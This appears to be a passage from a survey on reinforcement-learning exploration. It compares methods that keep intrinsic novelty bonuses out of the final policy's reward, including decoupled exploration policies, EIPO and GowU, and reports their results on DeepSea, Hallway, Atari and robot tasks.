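### Giving exploration its own policy

Training the final policy on the task reward alone removes the conflict between bonus and task from its objective. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2021), in *Decoupled Reinforcement Learning to Stabilise Intrinsically-Motivated Exploration*, train two policies. An exploration policy gathers data and trains on the task reward plus the bonus. An exploitation policy trains on the same data with the task reward alone, and the designer keeps only this policy.

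Learning from another policy's experience is difficult. To correct for the difference between the policies, the program can weight each step by the exploitation policy's probability of taking the chosen action, divided by the exploration policy's probability of taking it. If those probabilities are 90% and 1%, the step gets a weight of 90. A few such steps can dominate an update. Schäfer and colleagues saw unstable weights that appeared to coincide with drops in performance, and they reduced the instability by penalising differences between the two policies.

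The experiments used two small families of tasks. In DeepSea, the agent moves down a grid and must keep choosing the correct direction to reach the far corner. In Hallway, it must walk to a goal and stay there, even when there are unexplored cells beyond. In one DeepSea task and two of the harder Hallway tasks, the separate policies reached high returns in up to 40% fewer episodes than the best agents trained on the combined reward. The separate policies were also less sensitive to the bonus weight in an easy DeepSea task.

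The results were mixed. In the longest Hallway with nothing beyond the goal, an ordinary agent with the ICM bonus averaged 1.16 over training, while the best exploitation policy averaged 0.55. Exploitation policies trained with Q-learning did well in DeepSea but poorly in Hallway.

Chen and colleagues adapted the approach for Atari, adding a penalty that kept the exploration policy close to the task-only policy. On the games where RND helped, the average score was 1.54, compared with 427 for RND with the same normalisation. The penalty may have caused the low score, since a task-only policy that has found no reward is a poor one for an explorer to stay close to. Because this was a modified version, the result doesn't show that every separate exploration policy would fail.

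*Intrinsic Reward Policy Optimization for Sparse-Reward Environments* (2026) trains several exploratory policies, each on its own bonus. It then measures how changes to those policies would affect the task reward and uses the result to update a base policy. This update is a substitute for the base policy's own gradient, so the two may not always agree.

Mhammedi and Cohan (2026) use no exploration policy in *Decoupling Exploration and Policy Optimization*. Their method, GowU, runs many copies of a game with mostly random actions and regularly saves their states. When a copy loses a life, GowU restarts it from the surviving copy with the highest score, using the RND error to break ties. The RND error therefore guides the search but is never used as a reward. A PPO agent then trains on the original game rewards, starting near the end of a successful run and then from earlier and earlier points.

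With sticky actions, the trained policies averaged 196,312 points in *Montezuma's Revenge* and 101,972 in *Pitfall!*, compared with published RND scores of 8,152 and −3. When Mhammedi and Cohan removed the RND error from the search in *Montezuma's Revenge*, exploration failed, so novelty can be essential to exploration without being part of the reward used to train the policy. GowU also solved tasks with a simulated robot hand, after a search that used an extra reward for touching the relevant object.

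These scores aren't directly comparable, because GowU can return a game to any saved state and RND can't. Physical robots usually can't be reset this way. The search also favours the copy with the most reward so far, so it may abandon a branch where giving up a small reward now would lead to a larger one later.

### How the methods compare

The guarantees that PBIM and GRM give about returns don't depend on how well the agent learns. A separate exploitation policy's reward never includes the bonus, so the bonus doesn't distort its objective either, but the policy needs data that covers the behaviour it is trying to learn. ADOPS and EIPO let the agent keep some of the bonus in the long run, but their guarantees depend on what the agent's critics or second policy have learned.

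| Method | What it guarantees | Main assumptions | Extra machinery | Largest test passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PBIM | Every policy keeps its task return | Episodes end; the bonus is future-agnostic | One running balance | DoorKey, when normalised |
| GRM | Every policy keeps its task return | Episodes end; the bonus is future-agnostic | Memory of recent bonuses | DoorKey |
| PIES | Ordinary learning once the bonus is gone | Enough training time remains | Fading schedule; a second value function in the original | Cart-pole |
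| ADOPS | The same optimal policies at convergence | Accurate critics; a stable final policy | Separate critics | *Montezuma's Revenge*: above PIES and GRM, not shown to beat RND |
| ADOPES | As ADOPS, once the correction is complete | As ADOPS | Separate critics and a schedule | *Montezuma's Revenge*: above RND, $p = 0.038$ |
| EIPO | An optimal policy if the constraint holds exactly | The task-only policy becomes optimal | Second policy and an adjustable multiplier | 61 Atari games |
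| HEPO | No guarantee of an optimal policy | The heuristic-only policy is a useful standard | Second policy and an adjustable multiplier | 29 simulated robot tasks |
| Separate exploration policy | The final policy's objective has no bonus | The data covers what that policy needs | Second policy and corrections for borrowed data | DeepSea and Hallway |
| GowU | The final policy's objective has no bonus | The simulator can return to saved states | Search phase before training | Three hard-exploration Atari games and simulated robot tasks |
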